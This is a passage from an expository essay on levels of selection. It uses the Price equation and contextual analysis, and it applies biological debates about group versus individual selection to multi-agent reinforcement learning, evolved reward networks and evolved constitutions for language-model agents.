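Which team is fitter can depend on whether we count members or offspring teams. Suppose one herd of ten deer grows to 40 and stays together, while another herd of ten grows to 20 and splits into four herds of five. The first herd is twice as fit as the second if we count deer, but it has no offspring herds, while the second has four.

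In *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat (2024) doubts that such disagreements can last. If herds have a maximum size, a type of deer can keep multiplying only by filling more herds, so in the long run both counts must favor the same type. Bourrat concludes that where groups have a size limit, the choice between the two measures is probably a matter of convention.

Teams in training usually have a fixed size. If a program copies whole teams of three, a team with four offspring teams also has 12 offspring agents, so the two counts are proportional. But many programs copy the best agents from all the teams and then form new teams from the mixture. The agents then have offspring but the teams don't, so selection is possible only between agents.

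A team's performance differs from its fitness in either sense. Suppose three robots in team A move 10 boxes each, while those in team B move 15, 4 and 1. Team A moves more boxes, 30 to 20. If the program then fills all six places with copies of the best robot, which is in team B, team B's members have six offspring and team A's have none. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), a theoretical paper about firms that use AI agents, uses separate symbols for performance and fitness. How closely the two are related depends on the firm or the program.

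### Splitting the change between two levels

The Price equation can divide selection into a part between groups and a part within them. To keep the derivation short, suppose that all groups are the same size and all copies are exact. Only the selection term is then left:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}}, \qquad \text{Cov}(w,z) = E(wz) - \bar{w}\bar{z}$$

Let $W_k$ be the average number of offspring per member in group $k$, and $Z_k$ the average trait value there. Within that group, the average of $wz$ is $\text{Cov}_k(w,z) + W_kZ_k$, by the definition of covariance. Averaging over all the groups gives $E(wz)$ for the whole population, so

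$$\text{Cov}(w,z) = E[\text{Cov}_k(w,z)] + E(W_kZ_k) - \bar{w}\bar{z}$$

The last two terms are the covariance of $W_k$ and $Z_k$, because $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{z}$ are also the averages of the group averages. Dividing by $\bar{w}$ gives the two-level equation, which Price published in 1972:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{Cov}(W_k,Z_k)}{\bar{w}}}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{E[\text{Cov}_k(w,z)]}{\bar{w}}}_{\text{within groups}}$$

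Suppose agents play in pairs, and the three possible pairs of cooperators (C) and defectors (D) are equally common. Every agent has a baseline of 1 offspring. A cooperator raises its partner's offspring by 1 and lowers its own by 0.5.

| Pair | Offspring of each member | Average, $W_k$ | Share of cooperators, $Z_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| CD | 0.5 for C, 2 for D | 1.25 | 0.5 |
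| DD | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean fitness is 1.25. The average of $W_kZ_k$ across pairs is (1.5 + 0.625 + 0)/3 = 0.708, and subtracting 1.25 × 0.5 leaves a between-pair covariance of 0.083. Dividing this by the mean fitness gives +0.067.

CD is the only pair whose members differ. The covariance within that pair is (0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0)/2 − 1.25 × 0.5 = −0.375. The average over the three pairs is −0.125, and dividing by 1.25 gives −0.100.

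The total change in the cooperators' share is −0.033. Counting offspring confirms this, since cooperators have 3.5 of the 7.5 offspring and their share falls from 50% to 46.7%. Pairs with more cooperators do better, but the defector does better than the cooperator within a mixed pair, and here the effect within pairs is larger.

### A group effect without any interaction

The between-group term can be positive even if group membership has no effect on how many offspring an agent has. If, in the same three pairs, every cooperator has 2 offspring and every defector has 1, regardless of partner, the pair averages are 2, 1.5 and 1. The between-pair term is then +0.111 and the within-pair term is +0.056, so the equation attributes two thirds of the change to selection between pairs.

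The philosopher Elliott Sober made this point in 1984 with organisms whose fitness depends only on their own height. If each group contains organisms of just one height, all the variation is between groups. The equation then attributes the entire change to group selection, although most biologists would say there was none.

With learning agents, it would be easy to mistake selection between members for selection between teams. Teams with more skilled members tend to score higher and leave more copies, even if the members never affect one another. A ranking of teams therefore can't show that teamwork contributed to their success.

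### Contextual analysis

In *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, Heisler and Damuth (1987) offered a remedy called contextual analysis. They took it from the social sciences, where researchers might ask whether a school affects its pupils' results beyond the effect of the pupils' own backgrounds.

The method treats the group's average as a second trait of each individual. It then finds the line that best predicts fitness from both traits:

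$$w = a + \beta_1 z + \beta_2 Z + e$$

Here $a$ is a constant, $e$ is the error, and $\beta_2$ measures how fitness differs between individuals that have the same trait but belong to groups with different trait averages. On this approach, group selection requires a nonzero $\beta_2$.

When cooperators ($z = 1$) have 2 offspring and defectors ($z = 0$) have 1, the regression line is $w = 1 + z$. It has no group term, so $\beta_2$ is zero and contextual analysis correctly detects no selection between groups.

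For the pairs in which cooperators help their partners, fitness is $1 - 0.5z + p$, where $p$ is 1 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. The pair's average is $Z = (z+p)/2$, so $p = 2Z - z$, and

$$w = 1 - 1.5z + 2Z$$

The change in cooperation is then

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\beta_1\text{Var}(z) + \beta_2\text{Var}(Z)}{\bar{w}} = \frac{-1.5 \times 0.25 + 2 \times 0.167}{1.25}$$

which comes to −0.300 for individuals and +0.267 for pairs. The total is still −0.033, but both parts are much larger than in the two-level Price equation.

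The figure is −1.5 rather than −0.5 because the calculation holds the pair's average constant. An agent in a mixed pair can switch from defecting to cooperating without changing that average only if its partner switches the other way. The agent then loses 0.5 by cooperating and another 1 because its partner stops helping.

Bourrat reports Okasha's objection that this makes little biological sense, because an individual interacts with its neighbors and not with its neighbors plus itself. The neighbor approach instead uses the partner's trait in place of the pair's average. Its coefficients are −0.5 and +1, the actual cost and benefit. The two parts are −0.100 and +0.067, which match the Price figures only by coincidence and would not match them if the cost were 0.4.

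### Groups that all do equally well

Contextual analysis can also indicate group selection when every group has the same fitness. Okasha's example has 50 organisms, large or small, in five groups of ten. Food is limited, so each group leaves exactly 20 offspring, and the large organisms take more than their share. In a group of nine large organisms and one small one, each large organism leaves about 2.2 offspring and the small one leaves none. In a group of one large organism and nine small ones, the large one leaves 6 and each small one leaves about 1.6.

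Small organisms fall from 50% of the population to 29%, a change of −0.21. The two-level Price equation assigns all of this change to selection within groups. Contextual analysis splits it into −0.35 from individual selection and +0.14 from group selection. The group term is positive because any organism does better among small companions.

Biologists call this soft selection. A training program would produce it by replacing the worst member of each team with a copy of that team's best member. Each team keeps the same number of places, so no team can take places from another.

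Okasha admits there is a case for both answers but prefers contextual analysis. On that view, Lewontin's principle that selection at a level requires differences in fitness at that level applies only to the second kind of multilevel selection, in which groups have offspring groups. This is consistent, but it stretches the term "group selection". Small companions help an organism because they compete only weakly with it for their group's food, and it is natural to call that competition within groups. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson also deny that such a case is group selection.

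An unmeasured cause can also bias contextual analysis, as it can any regression. For example, the program might happen to put pairs with more cooperators on maps with more food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* quotes Heisler and Damuth as writing that the method "alone cannot demonstrate causal relationships".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Okasha's later view that neither contextual analysis nor the Price equation works for every kind of selection, though the Price equation may be more useful for some cases of selection among genes. The *t* variant in mice shows why. We can treat a male with one copy of *t* as a group of two gene variants. Because *t* gets into more than half of his sperm, the Price equation's within-group covariance is positive, which correctly indicates selection within the animal.

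### Is the level a fact?

We can also derive −0.033 without mentioning selection between pairs. Two thirds of cooperators have a cooperating partner, compared with one third of defectors. On average, then, cooperators gain a third of an offspring more from their partners' help than defectors do, but lose half an offspring by cooperating. The net effect is −0.167. Multiplying this by the variance of 0.25 and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.25 gives −0.033. This is Hamilton's rule again, with a relatedness of one third.

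Some philosophers think neither description is more correct. Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended this kind of pluralism in 1988. If we treat an individual's companions as part of its environment, we can follow the individuals and leave nothing out. The biologist Benjamin Kerr and Godfrey-Smith later showed that the two kinds of model can be mathematically equivalent. For the mixed pair, one model might give the cooperator 0.5 offspring and the defector 2, while the other might give the pair 2.5 offspring, 20% of them cooperators. We can calculate either set of numbers from the other.

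Conventionalism is the view that the level of selection depends on how we choose to describe a process. To explain it, Bourrat's *Supplementary Material for Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* uses Dawkins's comparison of the choice between organisms and genes to a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that we can see as facing either of two ways.

The first of Bourrat's two arguments for a version of this view is that selection at different levels can appear to conflict because fitness is measured over different periods. Asexual organisms can multiply faster than sexual ones, but sexual species tend to last longer before going extinct. Selection among organisms therefore seems to favor asexual reproduction, while selection among species seems to favor sexual reproduction. In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, Bourrat (2015) argues that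 biologists measure the organisms over a short period and the species over a long one, in which the environment is more likely to change. Asexual reproduction may be better in stable conditions and worse in changing ones. If we measured both levels over the same period, the conflict would disappear.

This is a good warning against comparing a team's results over a month with its members' results over a day. But it doesn't cover the pairs of cooperators and defectors, where the two terms have opposite signs within a single round. Bourrat could reply that the terms are only two parts of one process, since the 2015 paper accepts multilevel models as useful tools for breaking a complicated process among individuals into parts.

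The second argument is that a group is made of its members, so selection on one can't be fully independent of selection on the other. Bourrat tests the formulas with two groups of two. The members' trait values are 1 and 2 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other, and each member has as many offspring as its trait value. In the two-level Price equation, the strength of selection is 0.5 both within and between groups. Bourrat then changes one member's trait from 2 to 1 but keeps its number of offspring the same. Selection within that group falls to 0.25, and selection between groups doubles to 1. Contextual analysis fails a similar test: the individual coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and the group coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.85.

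So we can't vary the two coefficients independently. But Bourrat's 2021 book argues that levels are real, not just conventional, for groups that are functional units, meaning that their members interact in a way that makes them a bounded system.

Realists think that there is a fact about the level at which selection acts, whichever formula we use. They have several replies:

- Sober's test is to imagine moving an organism to a different group. If its chances of surviving or reproducing would change, the group makes a causal difference. Sober and Wilson accept that a model of individuals can predict the outcome but deny that it explains it.
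- Wilson defines a group by its interactions. An organism's group for a given trait consists of the others whose trait affects its fitness. If nobody affects anyone else, there are no groups, and the false group effect disappears.
- Okasha accepts that a group's fitness must depend on something about its members, but says that this need not be their fitness. Bourrat objects that the two can't stay separate in the long run if groups have a maximum size.
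- Lloyd, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies to Bourrat that contextual analysis was never meant to settle in theory what the units are. Scientists have to apply it to real populations and use judgment about which groups to compare.

Realists disagree about whether the first kind of multilevel selection is group selection. Boucher (2023), in *An argument for global realism about the units of selection*, holds that there is nearly always a fact about the level at which selection acts, but that in this kind it acts among the members, because the groups don't reproduce, their fitness is just the sum of their members' fitness, and we could describe the process without them. Sober would call the same process group selection.

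The conventionalists are right that no fact settles whether pairs contributed +0.067 or +0.267, because the figure depends on the formula chosen. But if someone gave the agents new partners, cooperation would fall faster, slower or at the same rate as before, whichever formula was used. The realists' case is strongest when it rests on changes like this one, which programmers can make but biologists mostly have to imagine.

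### Changing the pairs, the credit and the copying

Three changes to the training code are especially useful for telling selection between teams from selection between their members. The first is to reshuffle the teams, so that agents play with random partners. The second is to reassign credit, so that the number of copies each member leaves depends on the team's average result instead of the member's own. The third is to copy whole teams and keep the copies together.

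The table shows how each change would affect the share of cooperators in one round. The figures are for a large population in which half the agents cooperate. Copies are exact, and their number matches the number of offspring in the earlier examples. The original pairs are CC, CD and DD in equal numbers.

| Training rule | Cooperators help their partners | Cooperators have 2 copies whoever their partners are |
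|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, own credit | −0.033 | +0.167 |
| Random pairs, own credit | −0.100 | +0.167 |
| Original pairs, shared credit | +0.067 | +0.111 |
| Original pairs, copied whole | +0.067 | +0.111 |

Reshuffling real agents into random pairs carries out the test Sober imagined and distinguishes a false group effect from a real one. If cooperators do equally well with any partner, random pairing leaves the result at +0.167, so the group effect is false. If cooperators help their partners, random pairing makes cooperation fall three times as fast, because fewer cooperators meet each other.

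Shared credit and whole-team copying both make cooperation rise instead of fall. Both schemes give the two members of a pair the same number of copies, so the within-pair term is zero and only the between-pair term of +0.067 remains. The two schemes produce identical results after one round, so a rise in cooperation doesn't show that teams are reproducing.

A second round can distinguish the two. Suppose the program with shared credit pairs the new agents at random, while the other program keeps copied pairs together. The share of cooperators then reaches about 61.5% in the first program and 63.0% in the second. Copied pairs resemble their parent pairs, so more of the differences between pairs remain for selection to act on.

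Biologists found a similar contrast in models of group selection. Most early models assumed that migrants from all groups mixed in a common pool before founding new groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Montgomery Slatkin and Michael Wade showed in 1978 that much more variation between groups survives if the founders of each new group come from a single existing group. Group selection can then work under a much wider range of conditions.

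Poultry breeders have made the same change with hens. The hens that lay the most eggs in a shared cage are often aggressive ones that keep food from the others. Bourrat describes experiments in which breeders selected the most productive cages instead of the most productive hens, and the overall yield rose sharply within a few generations.

Running an agent without its team gives another comparison. Michod (2022) discusses counterfactual fitness, the fitness that would result if a trait had no effects that depended on the group. A cooperator that gave help but received none would have 0.5 offspring, and a defector would have 1. Subtracting these figures from the actual numbers of offspring leaves the part due to partners. Bourrat objects that this approach divides up fitness without explaining how partners changed the agent's behavior, and leaves the observer to decide what counts as a group.

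An engineer can partly answer the first objection by recording what the agent does as well as how often the program copies it. If an agent cooperates in 80% of its games with its team but only 30% with strangers, its cooperation depends on its companions.

That possibility also complicates the reshuffling test. Agents that have trained together may have learned signals or habits that strangers don't share, so their scores could fall after a reshuffle only because they have lost familiar partners. To check, the engineer can give every agent a new partner and equal time to adapt before any agents are copied. In half the runs, the new partner is as cooperative as the old one, and in the other half it is chosen at random. If cooperation spreads equally well in both halves, the mix of cooperators and defectors in each team didn't affect how well it spread.

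## Can a reward module be selected apart from the policy it trains?

A reward module affects an agent's behavior mainly through what the policy learns, since the module does not choose actions itself. No one can therefore judge a module until a policy has trained on it. A program could treat the module as another hyperparameter and copy it along with the policy, as population-based training does with learning rates. It could also score modules separately and copy them without the policy.

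### Judging a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined what makes one reward better than another. An agent learns from a reward function $r$ throughout its life. A separate function $F$ then scores the whole life, for example by counting the food the agent ate. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected score:

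$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; E\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history of everything that happens when the agent learns from $r$, and the average covers all the environments it might face. A designer (or evolution) searches for a reward that leads to high scores, and for each candidate reward, the agent searches for behavior that earns it.

The best reward may not be the score itself. In one experiment, a simulated bird was scored by how many worms it ate in 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm was always at the end of one corridor, but the bird couldn't see it without going there. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors.

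| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Only for eating | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a model that kept predicting food where the bird had once found some, so it got stuck. The best reward gave some weight to eating but much more to actions the bird hadn't tried recently, which kept it checking all three corridors.

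In another experiment, food appeared in two boxes only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made a hungry agent prefer opening boxes to doing nothing, so the agent "played" with the boxes before they contained any food and was ready when the food arrived.

These rewards help because the agents are limited. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Creatures without that understanding do better if they also value things like food and sex.

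However, in the boxes experiment, the experimenters tried 54,000 reward functions and picked the best. None of them left offspring, so the search was not natural selection. Singh and colleagues deliberately left open what process would search for the reward. Their framework explains why selection might favor a reward that differs from the score, but an experiment on selection needs reward functions that reproduce.

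### Cleanup and Harvest

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) selected reward modules separately from policies in groups of agents whose interests conflicted. They used two games, each with five players and 1,000 steps per episode.

In Cleanup, players earn 1 point for each apple they collect, but apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a nearby body of water. Each episode begins with so much waste that no apples can grow. Somebody has to leave the orchard to clean up the waste, which earns no points, while the other players can stay and collect apples.

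In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Each player has an incentive to take every apple it can reach, but the group would collect more over the episode if everyone left some unpicked.

Players in both games can also "tag" one another. The tagger loses 1 point and the victim loses 50, so players can use tagging to punish freeloaders.

Each agent learned from its points plus an extra reward computed by a tiny neural network:

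$$r_i = r_i^E + u_i, \qquad u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

where $r_i^E$ is agent $i$'s points from the game and $u_i$ is the extra, or intrinsic, reward. The list $\mathbf{f}_i$ has one number for each of the five players, with the agent's own number first. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has only two hidden nodes, so $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ contain just 14 numbers between them. Gradient descent never changed these numbers. They changed only when the training program copied and mutated them.

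In the most successful version, each player's entry in $\mathbf{f}_i$ was a running total of its recent points:

$$e_j^t = 0.975\,e_j^{t-1} + r_j^{E,t}$$

An apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. This fading total lets an agent compare how well players have been doing lately, even if they ate at different times. Another version, which used each player's prediction of its own future points, did worse and was less stable, probably because the predictions were useless until the agents had learned to make them well.

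### Three ways to evolve a reward

Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents and drew five of them for each episode. They compared three designs:

- **Individual networks, random partners.** Each agent had its own reward network, and the program copied both according to the agent's own points.
- **Individual networks, matched partners.** The program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank, which is called assortative matching.
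- **Shared networks, random partners.** The program kept reward networks in a separate population. For each episode, it drew one reward network and gave it to all five players. It copied policies according to their own points, and reward networks according to the group's total.

They also trained agents without reward networks.

| Reward network | Partners | Group's points in Cleanup | Group's points in Harvest |
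|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Matched | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Matched | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | About as high as with matching | About as high as with matching |

In Harvest, a group gets a total of 400 if everyone grabs apples as fast as possible. The shared networks also did as well as a reward hand-designed by Edward Hughes and colleagues, which penalizes an agent for earning more or less than the other players.

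A simplified version of Cleanup shows why individual networks with random partners did so badly. Suppose each of five players gets 10 apples, plus 3 for every player who cleans, and each cleaner loses 5. Everyone gets 20 if all five clean and 10 if nobody does. But a player who starts cleaning gains 3 and loses 5, whatever the others do. A generous reward network that makes its agent clean therefore leaves that agent 2 apples worse off and gives the other four players 12 in total. With random partners, those four are no more likely than anyone else to have generous networks, so selfish networks spread.

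Assortative matching changes this because cleaners mostly play with cleaners and get 20 apples each, while non-cleaners get 10. It depends on an honest signal and is related to the greenbeard effect, named after Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others with green beards. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) reaches a related theoretical result, that selection can favor caring about the other player's payoff in two-player games, but the analysis assumes that players know how altruistic their opponents are.

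Wang and colleagues' agents had no such knowledge, so the program measured cooperation for them. In Cleanup, it counted the steps an agent spent cleaning in the last episode. In Harvest, it used a much cruder measure, how far an agent's points fell below the group's average. An agent that was bad at finding apples, or that other players kept tagging, would also count as cooperative.

Matching had no effect on agents without reward networks. This makes sense if every policy quickly learned to stop cleaning, because there were then no lasting differences in cooperation to match agents by. The reward networks could preserve such differences because learning didn't alter the networks.

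Sharing a network solves the problem without any signal. In the simplified game, a generous network that makes all five players clean has a group total of 100, and a selfish one has 50. Scoring the network by the group's total follows from sharing, because all five players use the same network and the sum of its users' points is the group's total. Hamilton's rule also favors the generous network. The players have identical reward networks, even if their policies are quite different, and the 12 apples that cleaning gives to the others outweigh the 2 the cleaner loses.

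The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of sharing a reward network from the effect of putting reward networks in their own population, because the shared design did both. A useful comparison would keep the separate population but give each of the five players a different reward network, scored by that player's points. The simplified game suggests that selfish networks would win again, since a generous network would still lower the points of the player using it.

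### What the networks came to reward

In Cleanup, one of the two numbers in $\mathbf{v}$ ended up close to zero, so the evolved network's output depended almost entirely on one hidden node. In Harvest, both numbers were large and had opposite signs.

As an invented example, suppose both hidden nodes add up the other players' recent points and multiply the sum by 0.1, but the second node also subtracts 2. The first element of $\mathbf{v}$ is 1. If the second element is 0, the agent's extra reward rises with the others' total. If it is −2, the extra reward is 1.6 when the others' total is 16, 2 when it is 20, and 1 when it is 30, so the reward rises with their total up to a point and then falls.

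Wang and colleagues interpret the real networks in much the same way. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, they may also have needed a reason to object when others took too many apples.

This is plausible, but the weights alone don't establish it. If most of the final networks descended from one ancestor, their similar weights would be weak evidence that the game favored those weights. Swapping the evolved networks between the two games and training new policies would be a better test. If the Cleanup network worked as well in Harvest as the Harvest network did, the Harvest network's extra complexity would look more like an accident of descent.

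In Harvest, groups with shared networks based on recent points divided their apples very equally and rarely tagged each other. Tagging was more common in groups with individual networks, which helps explain their low totals, since a tagged player loses 50 points. In Cleanup, even successful groups were less equal, perhaps because the game doesn't require everyone to clean.

### Two populations with two scores

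The shared design has two populations, and each separately meets Lewontin's conditions. Policies vary, pass on their weights, and leave more copies if they earn more points for themselves. Reward networks vary, pass on their 14 numbers, and leave more copies if the groups that use them earn more points in total.

| | Policies | Reward networks |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | The policy's weights, plus its learning rate and a setting for exploration | The 14 numbers |
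| Interactor | One running agent | Five agents playing with the same reward network |
| Score | The agent's own points | The group's total points |
| Source of new variation | Gradient descent, and mutation of the two settings | Mutation only |

The program draws five policies, lets them play one episode and returns them to the population. It never copies the five as a group, so the group is an interactor with no offspring, much as in the first kind of multilevel selection. The program doesn't copy a whole agent either, if an agent means a policy together with its reward network.

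The two kinds of copying can work against each other. Suppose four players in the simplified game clean and the fifth doesn't. The cleaners get 17 apples each and the shirker gets 22, so the program is more likely to copy the shirker's policy, even though all five have the same generous reward network. But if that network makes cleaning more rewarding than shirking, gradient descent will push the copies back towards cleaning. The high group totals suggest that this learning usually outweighed the copying of shirkers' policies.

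Selection could still favor policies that respond weakly to generous rewards. The program also copies learning rates according to individual points, so an agent that was slow to learn to clean might pass on its low learning rate. Tracking the learning rates of shirkers and cleaners would show whether this happened.

### Constant re-pairing

Wang and colleagues describe policies as the lower-level units and reward networks as the higher-level ones. They acknowledge that this isn't a standard case of multilevel selection, because the policies keep switching between reward networks.

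A more basic difference is that a cell is part of a deer, and a deer is part of a herd, but a policy isn't part of a reward network. The higher-level unit in Cleanup is the group of five, and the reward network is a component its members share. Policies and reward networks are more like the ants and acacias discussed earlier, two populations that evolve as part of each other's environment.

Wang and colleagues draw three comparisons, one of them with free-living microbes that sometimes form a multicellular structure, as slime mold does when it builds a stalk to spread its spores. Separate policies form temporary groups in a similar way, but nothing in the microbe example corresponds to a second population of reward networks.

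A reward module can also be compared to a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that bacteria can pick up from their surroundings or from each other, and that sometimes carries genes for cooperation. Both can move between hosts. But when a bacterium divides, its plasmids usually go with it, so they also benefit from their host's reproduction, whereas a shared reward network gains no copies when the program copies a policy it helped train.

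The third comparison is with a cultural norm, which can spread because the groups that follow it do well, whether or not particular individuals do. This comparison is closer, since people don't inherit norms genetically. The main difference is that people adopt norms by learning or imitation, whereas the program assigns a reward network to five players at random.

In population-based training, a mediocre learning rate can spread because it happens to be paired with good weights. A shared reward network can't benefit from good policies in this way for long, because each episode pairs it with a new random set of policies. The program also averages the network's score over many episodes, with each new one contributing only 0.1%, so lucky and unlucky pairings tend to even out. Random assignment also favors reward networks that work with many kinds of policy.

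But re-pairing also makes it harder to credit a reward network for training policies well. In the published algorithm, policies learn from an episode only after it ends. By the time this learning affects their behavior, they will probably be paired with a different reward network, which is credited with the points. A network that trains policies well therefore also raises its competitors' scores, which creates a small social dilemma among the reward networks.

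Reward networks could still affect their own scores through the policies' inputs. Each policy receives its last intrinsic reward as an input when it chooses its next move, so the same five policies could learn to clean when they have a generous network and to shirk when they have a selfish one. The network would then act partly as a signal shared by the group. Wang and colleagues say that evolving these networks is more like evolving a form of communication than like adding helpful hints to a sparse reward. An experimenter could test for this signaling by replacing the intrinsic-reward input with a constant. If the differences between the reward networks' scores disappeared, selection would have been acting mainly on the networks' effect as signals rather than on how they trained the policies.

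### Rewards that travel with the policy

An earlier system from DeepMind kept each reward module attached to its policy. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. Agents rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing, because the result came too late to show which of their thousands of actions had helped.

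Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, a table with one number for each of 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Gradient descent trained the agent's policy on this reward. When the program rated one agent sufficiently worse than another, it replaced the worse agent's policy, internal reward and hyperparameters together with copies of the better agent's. It then occasionally changed some of the copied numbers by 20%.

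The score was the estimated chance that a team of two copies of one agent would beat a team of two copies of the other. These teams didn't have to play each other. The program gave each agent a skill rating based on its games with mixed partners, and added teammates' ratings to get the team's rating. If one agent's rating is 100 points higher than another's, two copies of it lead by 200 points, which corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. This method could miss an agent that plays unusually well with copies of itself.

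In Capture the Flag, the program selected whole agents, which inherited their internal reward along with their other parts, while in Cleanup the program selected reward networks separately from the policies they trained.

Early in Capture the Flag training, the agents' internal rewards put a lot of weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later, that weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag both roughly doubled. These changes look sensible, and selection may have favored them because they trained better players. But the new weights may also have spread because they happened to belong to agents with good policies.

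Copying a reward module together with its policy preserves combinations that work, which matters because a reward that suits a beginner may be wrong for an expert. The DeepMind Lab results in the section on population-based training are consistent with this, since copying hyperparameters without weights did worst there. Copying the two separately makes it easier to measure the module's own contribution, but it breaks up successful pairs.

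### Rewards written as code

More recent systems often use a language model to write reward functions as code. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the language model combines pairs of reward functions into new ones. The system trains a policy with each new function and measures how closely the policy's behavior matches an expert's. It then keeps the best functions from the combined old and new generations. *LaRes* also evaluates a population of reward functions by the policies they train.

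*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes a clear case of selecting rewards apart from policies, because its population contains only reward functions. The policy that each reward function trains shows how good that function is, but the function's offspring inherit its code, not what the policy learned.

A reward can also remain useful after the policies it trained are gone. *GARDEN* (2026) describes a system that develops one reward program for a family of cooperative tasks, then uses it unchanged in scenarios that weren't available when it was designed.

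*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides rewards more finely, building each reward function as a weighted sum of modules, such as one for balance and one for speed. The functions are temporary, but the modules stay in a pool from one round to the next. In each round, a language model writes several revised versions of the pool, and the program trains policies with rewards built from them. It discards versions that do much worse than the previous best, then merges the rest. If several versions contain a module with the same name, only the best-performing one survives. If every version does too badly, the program goes back to the old pool.

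Across 17 simulated robot tasks, this method beat strong alternatives by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on handling objects. But its modules persist more than they multiply, because the merged pool holds only one version of each. The same is true of improvements in ELITE, the coding system that merges its agents' changes into a single successor.

The program also decides which modules deserve credit by combining a language model's assessment with a measure of how closely each module's reward rose and fell with the robot's performance during training. That measure can be high even when a module's reward rose as a result of better performance and did not cause it. Suppose the speed module teaches a robot to run, and staying upright is a side effect of running well. The balance module's reward will rise with performance and the module will get credit, even if removing it would have made no difference.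 Leaving modules out at random and comparing the results would be more reliable, but it would require many more training runs.

### Shared rules for language models

The closest recent analogue to the shared reward network may be a set of written rules. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents the same rules, or "constitution", in a game where two teams gather materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the game eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so agents have a reason to sabotage each other.

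The program scored each constitution by the group's productivity and survival, minus a penalty for conflict. It kept three populations of ten constitutions and used a language model to write modified versions of the better ones. The best constitution scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. The best constitution and the helpful-harmless-honest rules both led to two survivors and no conflict, so the gain between them came entirely from productivity, which rose from 30% to 91%.

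Here selection acts only on the shared module. The language model's weights stay fixed, so no second population of policies can evolve to exploit generous rules. Eliminating an agent has no lasting effect, because the next game starts with six agents again. Luck may have influenced which constitution was chosen, since the program scored each one on only two games during the search. The top score at that stage was 0.577, slightly above the winner's average of 0.556 over ten games.

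A reward module can be shared without being selected. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), five agents share a reward model, but the program trains that model as they play instead of copying better models over worse ones. The reward model is therefore in the same position as a single policy trained by gradient descent.

Wang and colleagues also assumed that agents could see exactly how many points the others were earning, which is rarely true outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed this assumption. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then uses the same predictions to estimate how well the others are doing from what those agents observe and do. The agents learned to cooperate in versions of both Cleanup and Harvest, though in Harvest the group earned more when agents could see the true rewards.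 Mohamed and colleagues chose the social preferences by hand rather than evolving them, so it remains to be seen whether selection would still favor generous reward networks if they had only these estimates.

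## When is a team or a whole population the thing selected?

A team is a unit of selection only if teams differ, their differences affect how many offspring teams they leave, and those offspring inherit the differences. In Cleanup, the groups of five that shared a reward network had a joint score but left no offspring teams, because the program drew new groups at random for each episode.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets the same standard for living things. A composite of once-independent parts forms a new Darwinian population only when variation, heredity and differential reproduction all operate at the level of the composite. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* points out that something outside the composite can impose these properties, and a training program can easily do this for teams.

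### How much a new team inherits

Suppose a program builds a new team of $n$ agents by copying $k$ randomly chosen members of an old team and drawing the rest at random from the whole population. If the old team's average trait is $Z$ and the population's average is $\bar{z}$, the new team's expected average is

$$\frac{k}{n}Z + \left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\bar{z}$$

The slope on $Z$, $k/n$, is the heritability of the team's average. Heritability is 1 if the program copies all the members and 0.2 if it copies one member of a team of five. In the second case, a team that cooperates 90% of the time, in a population that averages 50%, would have offspring teams that average 58%. If the program redraws every place from a large population, heritability is close to zero.

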